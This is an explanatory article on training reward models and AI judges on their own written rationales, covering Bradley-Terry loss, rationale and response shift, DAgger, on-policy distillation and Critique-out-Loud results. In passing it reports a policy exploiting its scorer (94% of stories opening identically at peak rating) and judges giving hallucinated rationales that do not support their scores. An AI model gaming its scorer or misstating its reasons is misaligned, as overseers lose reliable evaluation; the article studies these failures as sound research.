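# Training a scorer on its own rationales: train-test mismatch and self-reinforcing evaluation errors

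## Scorers that write a rationale before they score

Reward models and AI judges are scorers, language models that rate or compare a language model's responses. Some scorers output only a number. Others first write a rationale, a passage about what is right and wrong with the response, and then give a score or verdict. Many papers call this passage a critique. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large models, reports using a scorer that evaluates responses by generating text when it trained DeepSeek-V4 on tasks whose results are hard to verify. When a scorer writes a rationale first, its score depends partly on that rationale, so its developers have to decide whether to train it on rationales written by humans, by a stronger model, or by the scorer itself.

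### Why developers train language models with scorers

A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

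Further training turns such a model into an assistant. If a program can check the model's output, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use that check to train the model. Nobody can write such a check for tact or good storytelling, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a scorer to predict them. Finally, the model, now called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, the scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

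The scorer replaces human judges because the last step needs more judgements than people could supply. In the main experiments of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the policy wrote two stories for each of about 90,000 prompts, and the scorer compared each pair in both orders, producing roughly 180,000 verdicts in a single training run.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

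Scorers are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. In an example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The first does what the user asked, so it is the chosen response, y⁺, and the second is the rejected response, y⁻. In the standard procedure, human annotators make this choice. They may also write down their reasons, but the label records only which response they chose.

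A scorer that outputs numbers has to turn such labels into a scale. The common method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that a response wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ on prompt x becomes

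P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the scorer so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimising the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the scorer gives "Dolphin and shark" 1.5 and the longer list 0.5. The difference is 1, the implied probability that the first response wins is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of one minus the implied probability, so it pushes harder on a pair in the wrong order (0.73) than on a pair in the right order (0.27). Only the difference between the scores matters. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.5 means little on its own.

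### A reward head or a written verdict

Scorers that turn text into a preference have two main designs. One adds a reward head to a language model. The head is a small output layer, often a single linear map, that takes the model's internal state at the last token and returns one number. In the classic form, the model reads only the prompt x and the response y. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the part of the model that generates text. The model first writes a rationale c, and the head then scores all three together, giving r(x, y, c) instead of r(x, y). In the paper's example, a user asks how to improve reward models, and the response recommends better data and a different statistical model. The model writes a rationale that calls this correct but notes an omission, and the head returns 0.379. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same as before, with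 a rationale attached to each of the two responses.

The other design, the generative reward model, has no reward head. It gives its verdict as text. A typical prompt, which Lambert reproduces from an early chat benchmark, instructs the model to compare two responses, explain briefly, disregard their order and length, and finish with a letter in a fixed format. Training can treat rationale and verdict as one text to imitate. The loss that Mahan and colleagues use for this has two terms,

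−log p(verdict | x, y₁, y₂, c) − log p(c | x, y₁, y₂),

one for reaching the right verdict after a given rationale and one for writing that rationale in the first place.

Training a policy often still requires a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one option, which is to use the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict token. Another is to sample many rationales and count their verdicts. If 24 of 32 samples favor the first response, the estimated probability is 0.75 and the log-odds are log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. A reward head expresses the same preference with a score difference of 1.10.

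The term "generative reward model" is used loosely. *RRC* (2026) divides scorers into discriminative models, which map the response to a number, and generative models, which produce the reward through language. A scorer that writes a rationale and then applies a reward head to it has features of both, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists it as a special type of generative model. A narrower definition, in which a generative reward model has no reward head, separates this design from scorers that produce the reward through language alone.

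### What a written rationale adds

Ankner and colleagues argue that a classic reward head is limited because it has to do all its evaluating in one pass through the network. A model that writes a rationale before scoring makes another pass for each token of the rationale, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote, such as a count of the animals in a list.

Mahan and colleagues compared choosing directly with reasoning first, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any training as a scorer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the model agreed with the labels on 52.25% of pairs when it chose directly, which is close to guessing, and on 67.75% when it reasoned first and took a vote over several samples. Voting probably explains little of that rise, since it added only 1.6 points on the same dataset in a trained version. Training on UltraFeedback removed most of the advantage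 there, with versions with and without rationales, and a classic reward head, all reaching about 73 to 74%. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs come from other sources, the best version that wrote rationales still led the version without them, by 81.9% to 78.9%.

Results across the field are more mixed. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) partly supports this, reporting that models that critique before scoring do not consistently beat plain reward heads. But it also reports clear gains for scorers that reason at greater length, especially for large ones. Its own 14-billion-parameter model averaged 84.2 over three benchmarks, against 78.8 for a leading 70-billion-parameter model with a plain reward head. These figures suggest that Lambert's generalisation is too broad.

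The other benefit is that people can read the rationale. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses to a user who requested advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100. Expert annotators preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, so their verdicts alone would not have shown that they chose it for different reasons. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's matched none. It credited B with emoji and with a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it never checked their length.

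Reading a scorer's rationale is a limited check on its score. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists unreliable and hallucinated rationales among the known faults of AI judges, along with biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. Even when a rationale is sensible, the score may not follow from it.

### Three choices in training a scorer

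Anyone who trains such a scorer must choose who writes the training rationales, who supplies the labels, and whose responses the scorer will rate. These choices are largely independent, although researchers often make them together.

A reference rationale comes from a human or a stronger model. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques in training a generative reward model. Ankner and colleagues considered human critiques the ideal but took theirs from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a far larger model than the scorers they trained. A self-written rationale comes from the scorer in training or from a recent version of it. Mahan and colleagues relied mostly on self-written rationales and used the labels to separate those that led to correct verdicts from those that did not. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the scorer also trains on its own text, but the reward depends only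 on the checkable fields of its final output, and the free-form reasoning is not supervised.

Labels are external when they come from anywhere other than the scorer in training, such as human annotators or other models. *Robust Rubric Rewards*, for example, takes the median of the marks that several frontier models give to each criterion. External labels can still be wrong. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on Reddit votes on short stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts, rather than the votes, as labels for smaller scorers. A self-label is the scorer's own verdict, often the majority over several samples. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related practice, in which the model, with voting, provided its own feedback on open-ended questions.

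A scorer may rate responses like those it trained on, or responses from a policy that changes with each training step. Raychev and colleagues' smaller scorers learned from pairs of human-written stories and then compared stories written by a language model.

In the table, the first row is a common starting point, and each later row changes one choice.

| Arrangement | Training rationales | Labels | Responses in use | Main risk |
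|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Stronger model | External | Same kind as in training | In use the scorer writes rationales unlike those it trained on |
| New writer | Scorer itself | External | Same kind as in training | Mistakes in the scorer's rationales enter the training data, and the labels check only the verdict |
| New source of labels | Stronger model | Scorer itself | Same kind as in training | A flaw that the scorer systematically misses becomes part of its training target |
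| New responses | Stronger model | External | A policy in training | The policy drifts towards responses that the scorer has never learned to judge |

### Rationale shift and response shift

Two of these risks are easy to confuse, because both are forms of covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it meets in use. The input to a rationale-reading head consists of a prompt x, a response y and a rationale c. Its probability factors into three parts:

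p(x) · π(y | x) · q(c | x, y).

Here π is the source of the responses and q is the source of the rationales. Response shift is a change in π between training and use, and rationale shift is a change in q over the same period. These definitions also apply to a generative reward model, whose verdict likewise depends on the prompt, the response and the rationale.

The ocean animals example illustrates rationale shift. Suppose a stronger model wrote the training rationales, and for this pair it wrote that the longer answer names three species when the user wanted two. A weaker scorer may write instead that the longer answer is more detailed and more helpful, as the untrained judge did in Mahan and colleagues' example. A head trained only on the stronger model's rationales was not trained to score after a remark like that, even though the prompt and both responses are in the training set. Ankner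 and colleagues trained their reward head on the model's own critiques to reduce this mismatch.

Response shift can occur even when the scorer writes no rationale. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a policy was trained against a scorer that gave only a verdict. When the policy's rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The scorer had learned from stories by many different Reddit users, and had probably seen few pairs with identical openings. When a scorer does write rationales, response shift changes them too, because new responses call for new comments. Sampling the training rationales from the scorer itself brings q in training closer to q in use but does not change π.

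In the same experiments, the scorers that wrote rationales had been trained on their own rationales, and they were more accurate than the verdict-only scorers on fixed pairs of human stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only scorers produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the 32-billion-parameter evaluator. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two groups of scorers also differed in training method, so the reversal cannot be attributed to response shift alone.

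Does training a scorer on its own rationales close the gap between training and use, or does it preserve the scorer's errors? Is the answer the same for the reward head, the model that writes the rationales, and the labels?

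## What imitation learning says about training on one's own outputs

Rationale shift is a case of an older problem in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Researchers who trained machines this way to steer cars or play video games found that one small error could lead the machine into a situation the expert had never been in, where it had nothing to copy. Researchers in the field have also worked out how much such errors can hurt performance and when it helps to train a machine on its own mistakes.

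In imitation learning, a task is a series of T steps. At each step, a learner is in some state and chooses an action, which affects the next state. An expert provides examples of good actions. For a scorer writing a rationale, the state is the prompt, the response and the rationale so far. The action is the next token, which is added to that text to form the next state. By the time the scorer reaches its verdict, it has written much of the state itself.

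### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method, records what an expert did in each state and trains the learner to predict it. Fine-tuning a scorer on reference rationales is behaviour cloning. The method's weakness is that the learner trains only on states the expert reached.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of errors can then grow with the square of the length of the task. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's average error rate on the expert's states. Assume, to keep the argument short, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still on the expert's path. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate on the expert's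 states at that step. After the mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case it pays the full cost at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps and never more than T. Summing over the steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, or half of the highest possible cost. If errors did not compound, the expected cost would be 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

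A learner that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers from its first mistake makes about 10.9 mistakes in 50 steps on average, well below the bound of 25. But that is still more than twenty times the 0.5 expected if mistakes did not compound, and the quadratic growth does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction, in which a model trains with the correct previous output as its input but later has to use its own. The paper's formula for that example gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps at the same error rate.

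### DAgger

The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. In the first round the expert acts, and the learner trains on the states and actions this produces.
2. In each later round i, the expert and the current learner share control. At every step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner does.
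3. The expert labels every state visited in the round with the action it would take there, including the states where the learner acted.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, a validation test picks the best of the learners.

The mixing parameter β starts at 1 and falls. With βᵢ = 0.5ⁱ⁻¹, for example, the expert controls half of the steps in the second round and a quarter in the third. The expert shares control because early learners make many mistakes and would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better learner never reaches. The proof requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero. In practice, the simplest schedule, which drops β to 0 after the first round, often worked best. In Super Mario Bros., however, the halving schedule did slightly better, averaging a distance of 3,030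 against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let u, the recovery constant, be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run in which the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert finishes the task. Handing over one step later changes the run by one action of the learner. That change costs at most u, and it costs nothing unless the learner's action differs from the expert's. If this happens at a rate ε on the states the learner itself reaches, then moving the handover from the first step to the end, one step at a time, adds at most

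u · T · ε.

For u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 0.5, compared with 25 for behaviour cloning. The full theorem adds a constant that does not grow with T.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is the error rate on the expert's states in the behaviour cloning bound and on the states the learner reaches in the DAgger bound. The learner's states may be more varied, so a 1% error rate may be harder to achieve there, and a small model may not be able to achieve it. The recovery constant u matters just as much. If nobody can undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 25 again. The theorem also requires on the order of uT rounds, an expert who can label any state, and a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed learner in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove the result for strongly convex losses, a condition neural networks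 do not meet.

The DAgger experiments show how a learner benefits from training on states it reaches itself. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned learner sometimes got stuck against one, and more recordings of the expert did not help because none of them contained that position. With DAgger, the learner reached the position, received the expert's label for it, and learned to get free. In a kart-racing game, cloning also stopped improving with more data, while after 15 rounds of training the DAgger learner no longer fell off the track.

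### The learner's states and the expert's labels

DAgger takes its states from the learner and its labels from the expert, and its guarantee depends on both. When Mario is stuck against an obstacle, the learner keeps running into it. If the dataset stored that action as the target, the learner would be trained to repeat the mistake, even though the dataset included the state where it needed correction.

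A short calculation shows how little a model can learn from its own unfiltered actions. Suppose it samples an action a in state s with probability p(a | s), and training then makes the sampled action more likely. The average direction of the update is

Σₐ p(a | s) ∇ log p(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ p(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

When a model trains on actions it sampled itself, the updates towards different actions cancel on average. Any change comes from which actions it happened to sample, and repeated training on the same sample reinforces those chance differences.

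Training on one's own actions can still work if something outside the model selects or weights them, for example by keeping only the attempts that succeeded. This is called rejection sampling when the attempts are filtered and reinforcement learning when they are weighted. All the new information then comes from the selection or weighting. Mahan and colleagues do this when they sort self-written rationales by verdict, and the DAgger guarantee does not cover their procedure.

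### Exposure bias in generated text

Language models are trained in much the same way as the cloned Mario player. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, which is called teacher forcing, but in use it predicts from text it generated itself. This form of covariate shift is called exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss, and they apply imitation learning's error bounds to text generation. If ε is the average error per token on reference text, the total error over T generated tokens lies between Tε, when errors don't compound, and T²ε. To see where generated text falls in this range, they had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens and measured the model's distance from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia,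 which stood in for the expert.

Error grew faster than length, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. But the measured error was much closer to the lower limit of Tε than to the upper limit, which is several hundred times larger at a length of several hundred tokens. Error exceeded the lower limit by 61% when the model always chose its most probable token and by 39% when it sampled at random. The result also depends on the stand-in expert, a fine-tuned GPT-2, which may itself be a poor guide to how a damaged passage should continue.

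The study explains why a standard test can miss the problem. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, averages the error per token on reference text, so it never tests how well the model continues text it wrote itself. A scorer's loss on held-out reference rationales has the same limitation.

### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to train a model on its own outputs. At each position in a training text, they randomly feed the model either the correct previous token or one that the model has just generated. The probability of feeding the correct token starts at 1 and falls during training, much like DAgger's β. The target is always the next token of the reference text.

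On image captioning, the method raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and a captioning system that used it won a public competition in 2015. In the same experiment, replacing tokens at random, rather than with the model's own, scored 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise of any kind. A model that always received its own tokens from the start of training scored only 11.2.

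Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling, which replaces some words of the training text with the model's own samples, has an objective that favors the wrong distribution, so more data does not help. In a collection of two-word texts where half are "strong tea" and half are "heavy rain", a correct model would always continue "heavy" with "rain". But if the method replaces "strong" with the model's sample "heavy", the target is still "tea", so the model trains to write "heavy tea". If the method replaces the first word half of the time, the best-scoring model continues "heavy" with "rain" in 75% of cases and with "tea" in 25%. If it always replaces the first word, the best-scoring model ignores that word and picks "tea" or "rain" with equal probability. Huszár suspects that the method did well on image captions because training stopped before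 the model reached this optimum.

Scheduled sampling reuses a label from a different state, a flaw that DAgger avoids by having the expert label the state the learner actually reached. The flaw matters when a scorer is learning to write rationales, because the right next word depends on the words before it, and a word copied from a reference rationale may not fit a self-written one. An external preference label, however, remains valid after any self-written rationale, because the correct verdict on a pair of responses does not depend on the rationale.

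### On-policy distillation

If a stronger model is available, it can act as the expert for generated text. In on-policy distillation, the learner (the student) writes a text, and the stronger model (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for each next token in that text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to Agarwal and colleagues' 2024 Generalized Knowledge Distillation, and Lambert now lists on-policy distillation among the core methods for training a language model after pretraining.

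*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the standard loss. For each position in the student's text it is

Σₐ p_student(a | s) · log [p_student(a | s) / p_teacher(a | s)],

averaged over all positions, where s is everything the student has written up to that point. This quantity, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose only two continuations are possible after some prefix. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.7 × log 7 + 0.3 × log(1/3), or about 1.03, and training shifts the student towards the second continuation. The student's text supplies the states, and the teacher's probabilities decide which tokens become more likely.

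The table compares the methods by these two choices.

| Method | Source of the states | Target in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert's action in that state |
| DAgger | Expert at first, then increasingly the learner | Expert's action in that state |
| Scheduled sampling | Reference text with some of the learner's tokens | Reference token at the same position |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Teacher's probabilities in that state |
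| Unfiltered self-imitation | Learner | Learner's own action |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner's own action, weighted by a reward |

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation needs an expert that is competent in unusual states. A teacher that reads a prefix containing a false statement may continue the error, and the student then learns to do the same. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) ties DAgger's advantage to experts that can recover from the learner's mistakes, and treats the reliability of language-model teachers as an open question. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) also finds the teacher's guidance unreliable at times, and proposes letting the teacher write short continuations from selected points in the student's text. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports experiments showing that stronger teachers do not necessarily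 produce better students.

The survey also defines "on-policy" strictly, so text from an earlier version of the student counts as off-policy for the current one. Having the teacher score that text again produces new labels for old states. Many developers sample a model's own rationales once, before training starts. By this definition, those rationales become slightly more off-policy with every update.

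### When behaviour cloning is enough

Compounding errors are a possibility, and behaviour cloning does not always suffer from them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models. They proved that the penalty for long tasks disappears if three conditions hold. The total reward must have a fixed range however long the task is, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, and the class of models it can represent must include the expert. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's shortfall after n demonstrations is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

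8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of models the learner chooses from. T does not appear.

The proof considers whole sequences instead of single steps. Learner and expert produce the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a sequence is the same whichever of them is acting. The logarithmic loss keeps this chance small. If it is 1% for a sequence of 50 steps, the learner makes at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 mistakes per sequence on average, even if it never recovers. This is consistent with the figure of 25, because a learner that errs on 1% of steps is much worse than one that goes wrong in 1% of sequences. Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, cloning produces a learner that goes wrong in only a small share of sequences. They also show that no method that queries the expert during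 training can improve on this for every class of models.

A scorer that imitates a much larger model, as Ankner and colleagues' scorers did, probably fails the third condition. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a learner cannot represent its expert, errors can again grow with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, this happens with every objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those that train on the learner's own states. Training on its own rationales may therefore not be enough for a scorer that is too small for the task.

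The argument for training on the learner's own states is stronger when the expert is imperfect. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume an expert that departs from its best behaviour with some probability at each step. If that probability is 10%, only about one in 194 demonstrations of 50 steps has no lapses. Because lapse-free demonstrations become so rare, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs to match the expert at its best grows exponentially with length. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the number grows only with the square of the length. Sriraman and colleagues confirmed the advantage on school mathematics problems, but they sampled the teacher at a temperature of 4, which is far noisier than usual. Rationales from a strong model contain some errors, so the argument applies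 to them, but less strongly.

The expert's data may not contain the learner's states at all. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a "Goldilocks" regime of moderately difficult problems, which are feasible but not easily solved by plain cloning. The paper's corrections assume that the learner does not visit any state vastly more often than the expert did, and that the expert can recover from a mistake within one step. Under the first assumption, giving more weight to the relevant examples can correct the shift. For example, a scorer that often praises answers for their length can learn from the few cases where a stronger model does the same, but if the stronger model never does, the data contain no such cases to reweight.

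A model's own output can mislead it even when the same text appears in its training data. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes delusions in sequence models, which arise when a model treats its own earlier output as evidence about the world. For example, suppose a reference rationale says that an advertisement is under 100 characters. If the writer counted the characters, the sentence is good evidence, and a scorer trained on such rationales learns to rely on it. When the scorer later writes the same sentence as a guess, it is no longer good evidence, because nobody counted. Training on more kinds of text would not help, because the training data already include the sentence. The scorer has to see its own claims together with correct external labels to learn how far it can rely on them.

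### Measurements on agents and retrievers

Software agents are a severe test of these ideas because they may take up to 80 turns of reading files, running commands and editing code to fix one bug. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues studied this problem in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025). They represented the runs of a student and an expert as points in a continuous space and found that the two drifted further apart as the runs went on. To address this, they let the student start a task and had the expert take over at a random turn. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it. Training on such runs improved the success rate by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model, relative to cloning complete expert runs.

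Lauffer and colleagues trained only on the expert's turns and left the student's turns as context. They had good reason to, since performance could fall considerably when they fine-tuned students on the students' own runs, even though they had kept only runs that passed all the tests. The tests checked only the final repair, so some of the runs that passed contained long loops in which the student read the same files again and again, and training reinforced the habit.

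Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. Student and teacher share control turn by turn, the teacher's share falls over time, and the teacher labels every state. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent has to fix, a student with 8 billion parameters solved

- 7.7% before this training,
- 23.4% after cloning successful teacher runs,
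- 26.2% after on-policy distillation,
- 29.8% after DAgger.

The lead of 3.6 points over on-policy distillation amounts to only about 17 of the 466 problems tested, but a student half the size showed a similar lead of 3.9 points. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the early rounds, when a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck and the teacher can only label hopeless situations. The two methods also used different losses, so shared control may not explain the whole difference. The smaller student's divergence from the teacher, measured on states the student reached itself, is more direct evidence about covariate shift. Under cloning, this divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

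The most carefully controlled evidence comes from a simpler system. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers a question through a series of searches, each based on the passages already found. In ordinary training, those earlier passages are always correct. But when the model was used on questions that require four passages, 70% of its third searches built on at least one wrong passage. The model found a missing passage in 67% of cases when all the earlier passages were correct, and in 28% when they were not.

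Harder questions could explain part of that difference, so Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the same histories and ran the searches again. Success rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. The model's own mistakes had therefore lowered its success rate by about 11 percentage points, separately from any effect of question difficulty.

They then replaced half of the training histories with ones the model had produced. They used the list of correct passages to label each history, however many mistakes the history contained. The retrained model recovered from its mistakes far more often and did about as well as before on clean histories. Artificially inserting wrong passages gave roughly half of the improvement, and collecting histories from the model only once gave little more. The rest came from collecting new histories in every round of training, as the model and its mistakes changed.

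## Training the reward head on self-written critiques

Much like the retriever that Qiu and colleagues retrained, a reward head that reads critiques takes input that is partly written by the model itself, while its training label comes from elsewhere. Ankner and colleagues built a scorer of this kind, Critique-out-Loud (CLoud), and compared training its head on the model's own critiques with training it on critiques by a much larger model. The head trained on the model's own critiques did better on nearly every test. Rationale shift can explain this result, but the two training setups also differed in other ways.

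### How Critique-out-Loud trains a scorer

Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets that cover general chat, instruction following and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the better one. In a separate step, the 405B model critiqued each response individually, with instructions to discuss its good and bad parts without giving a numerical score.

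The scorers started out as Llama-3 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training had three steps:

1. The model learned to write critiques by imitating those of the 405B model.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote a new critique of every response in the dataset. These critiques replaced the reference critiques, while the preference labels stayed the same.
3. Ankner and colleagues added a new reward head and trained it together with the rest of the model.

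The third step minimises a joint loss. If ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ are the self-written critiques of the chosen and the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻)) − λ · [log p(ĉ⁺ | x, y⁺) + log p(ĉ⁻ | x, y⁻)].

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the head. The second trains the model to write the critiques it sampled in step 2. Ankner and colleagues added it so that the model would keep its ability to write critiques while the head was learning. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and its best value was 1.25 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one.

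### Results with and without self-written critiques

On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, CLoud models beat classic reward heads by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B. The 8B CLoud model also beat the 70B classic model in the chat and safety categories.

A second test, best-of-16, measures how useful the scores are for choosing among responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes 16 responses to each of 500 difficult prompts, and a judge compares the highest-scoring response with an answer by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A better scorer selects responses that win more of these comparisons.

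For the ablation, Ankner and colleagues trained a version of each model on the 405B model's critiques throughout training. When this version was used, its reward head still received critiques written by its own model. The first two rows of the table give the reported differences in percentage points, and the third row is calculated by subtraction.

| Comparison | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
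|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own critiques, against classic head | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Trained on own critiques, against trained on reference critiques | +5.60 | +3.03 | +3.31 | +1.56 |
| Trained on reference critiques, against classic head | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

In three of the four columns, the head trained on reference critiques did worse than a head given no critiques. Some of these differences are small and may be noise, but they suggest that critiques can hurt performance if the head was trained on critiques from a different writer. Training on reference critiques caused no significant loss only in the hard chat category at 70B.

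### Where the comparison with DAgger holds

In DAgger, the learner supplies the states and the expert supplies the labels. Step 3 uses the same division to train the reward head. The inputs contain critiques like those the head will receive in use, and the labels come from the 405B model's choice between the two responses, so they remain valid whatever the critique contains.

The model that writes the critiques gets no such help. In step 1 it learns to imitate the 405B model, and in step 3 it trains on its own samples. If it wrote in step 2 that a wrong answer was correct, the second term of the joint loss trains it to write that again. This is like training the Mario player on a dataset that records running into the obstacle as the right action.

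This term does have a use. Averaged over critiques from the step 2 writer, p_old, it equals

H(p_old) + KL(p_old ‖ p),

where H(p_old) is a constant and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only if the current writer p matches the old one. The term therefore holds the writer close to the version whose critiques the head is reading. That limits rationale shift, and it also preserves the writer's faults.

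Some shift remains between the critiques used in training and those written at test time, because Ankner and colleagues sampled the critiques only once and joint training then changed the model that writes them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a stronger form of this problem in a related system, where a model that grades critiques becomes inaccurate as reinforcement learning changes the critiques it reads. The paper proposes training the grader throughout reinforcement learning.

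A second source of shift is that in step 2, the model critiques the same responses whose reference critiques it has just trained on. It may have memorized some of those critiques, which would make its critiques of these responses better than its critiques of new ones. The head would then learn to rely on critiques slightly too much. Using one half of the data to train the model to write critiques and the other half to sample them would avoid this.

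### A bound on the cost of rationale shift

How much can a change of critic hurt? Take one prompt, one response and a trained head, and let ℓ(c) be the head's loss after reading critique c, with values between 0 and L. The critique comes from a distribution q_ref in training and from q_self in use. The expected loss in use exceeds the expected loss in training by

Σ_c [q_self(c) − q_ref(c)] · ℓ(c) ≤ L · Σ_{c: q_self(c) > q_ref(c)} [q_self(c) − q_ref(c)] = L · TV(q_self, q_ref).

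The inequality assumes the worst case, in which every critique that is more common in use than in training causes the maximum loss and every other critique causes none. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of critiques. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no critiques in common. Averaging over prompts and responses extends the bound to a test set. For a pair of responses with independently written critiques, the distance is at most the sum of the two responses' distances.

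Sampling the training critiques from the scorer itself reduces the distance to zero, apart from the shift described above. The loss in use then equals the loss in training, but both may be high.

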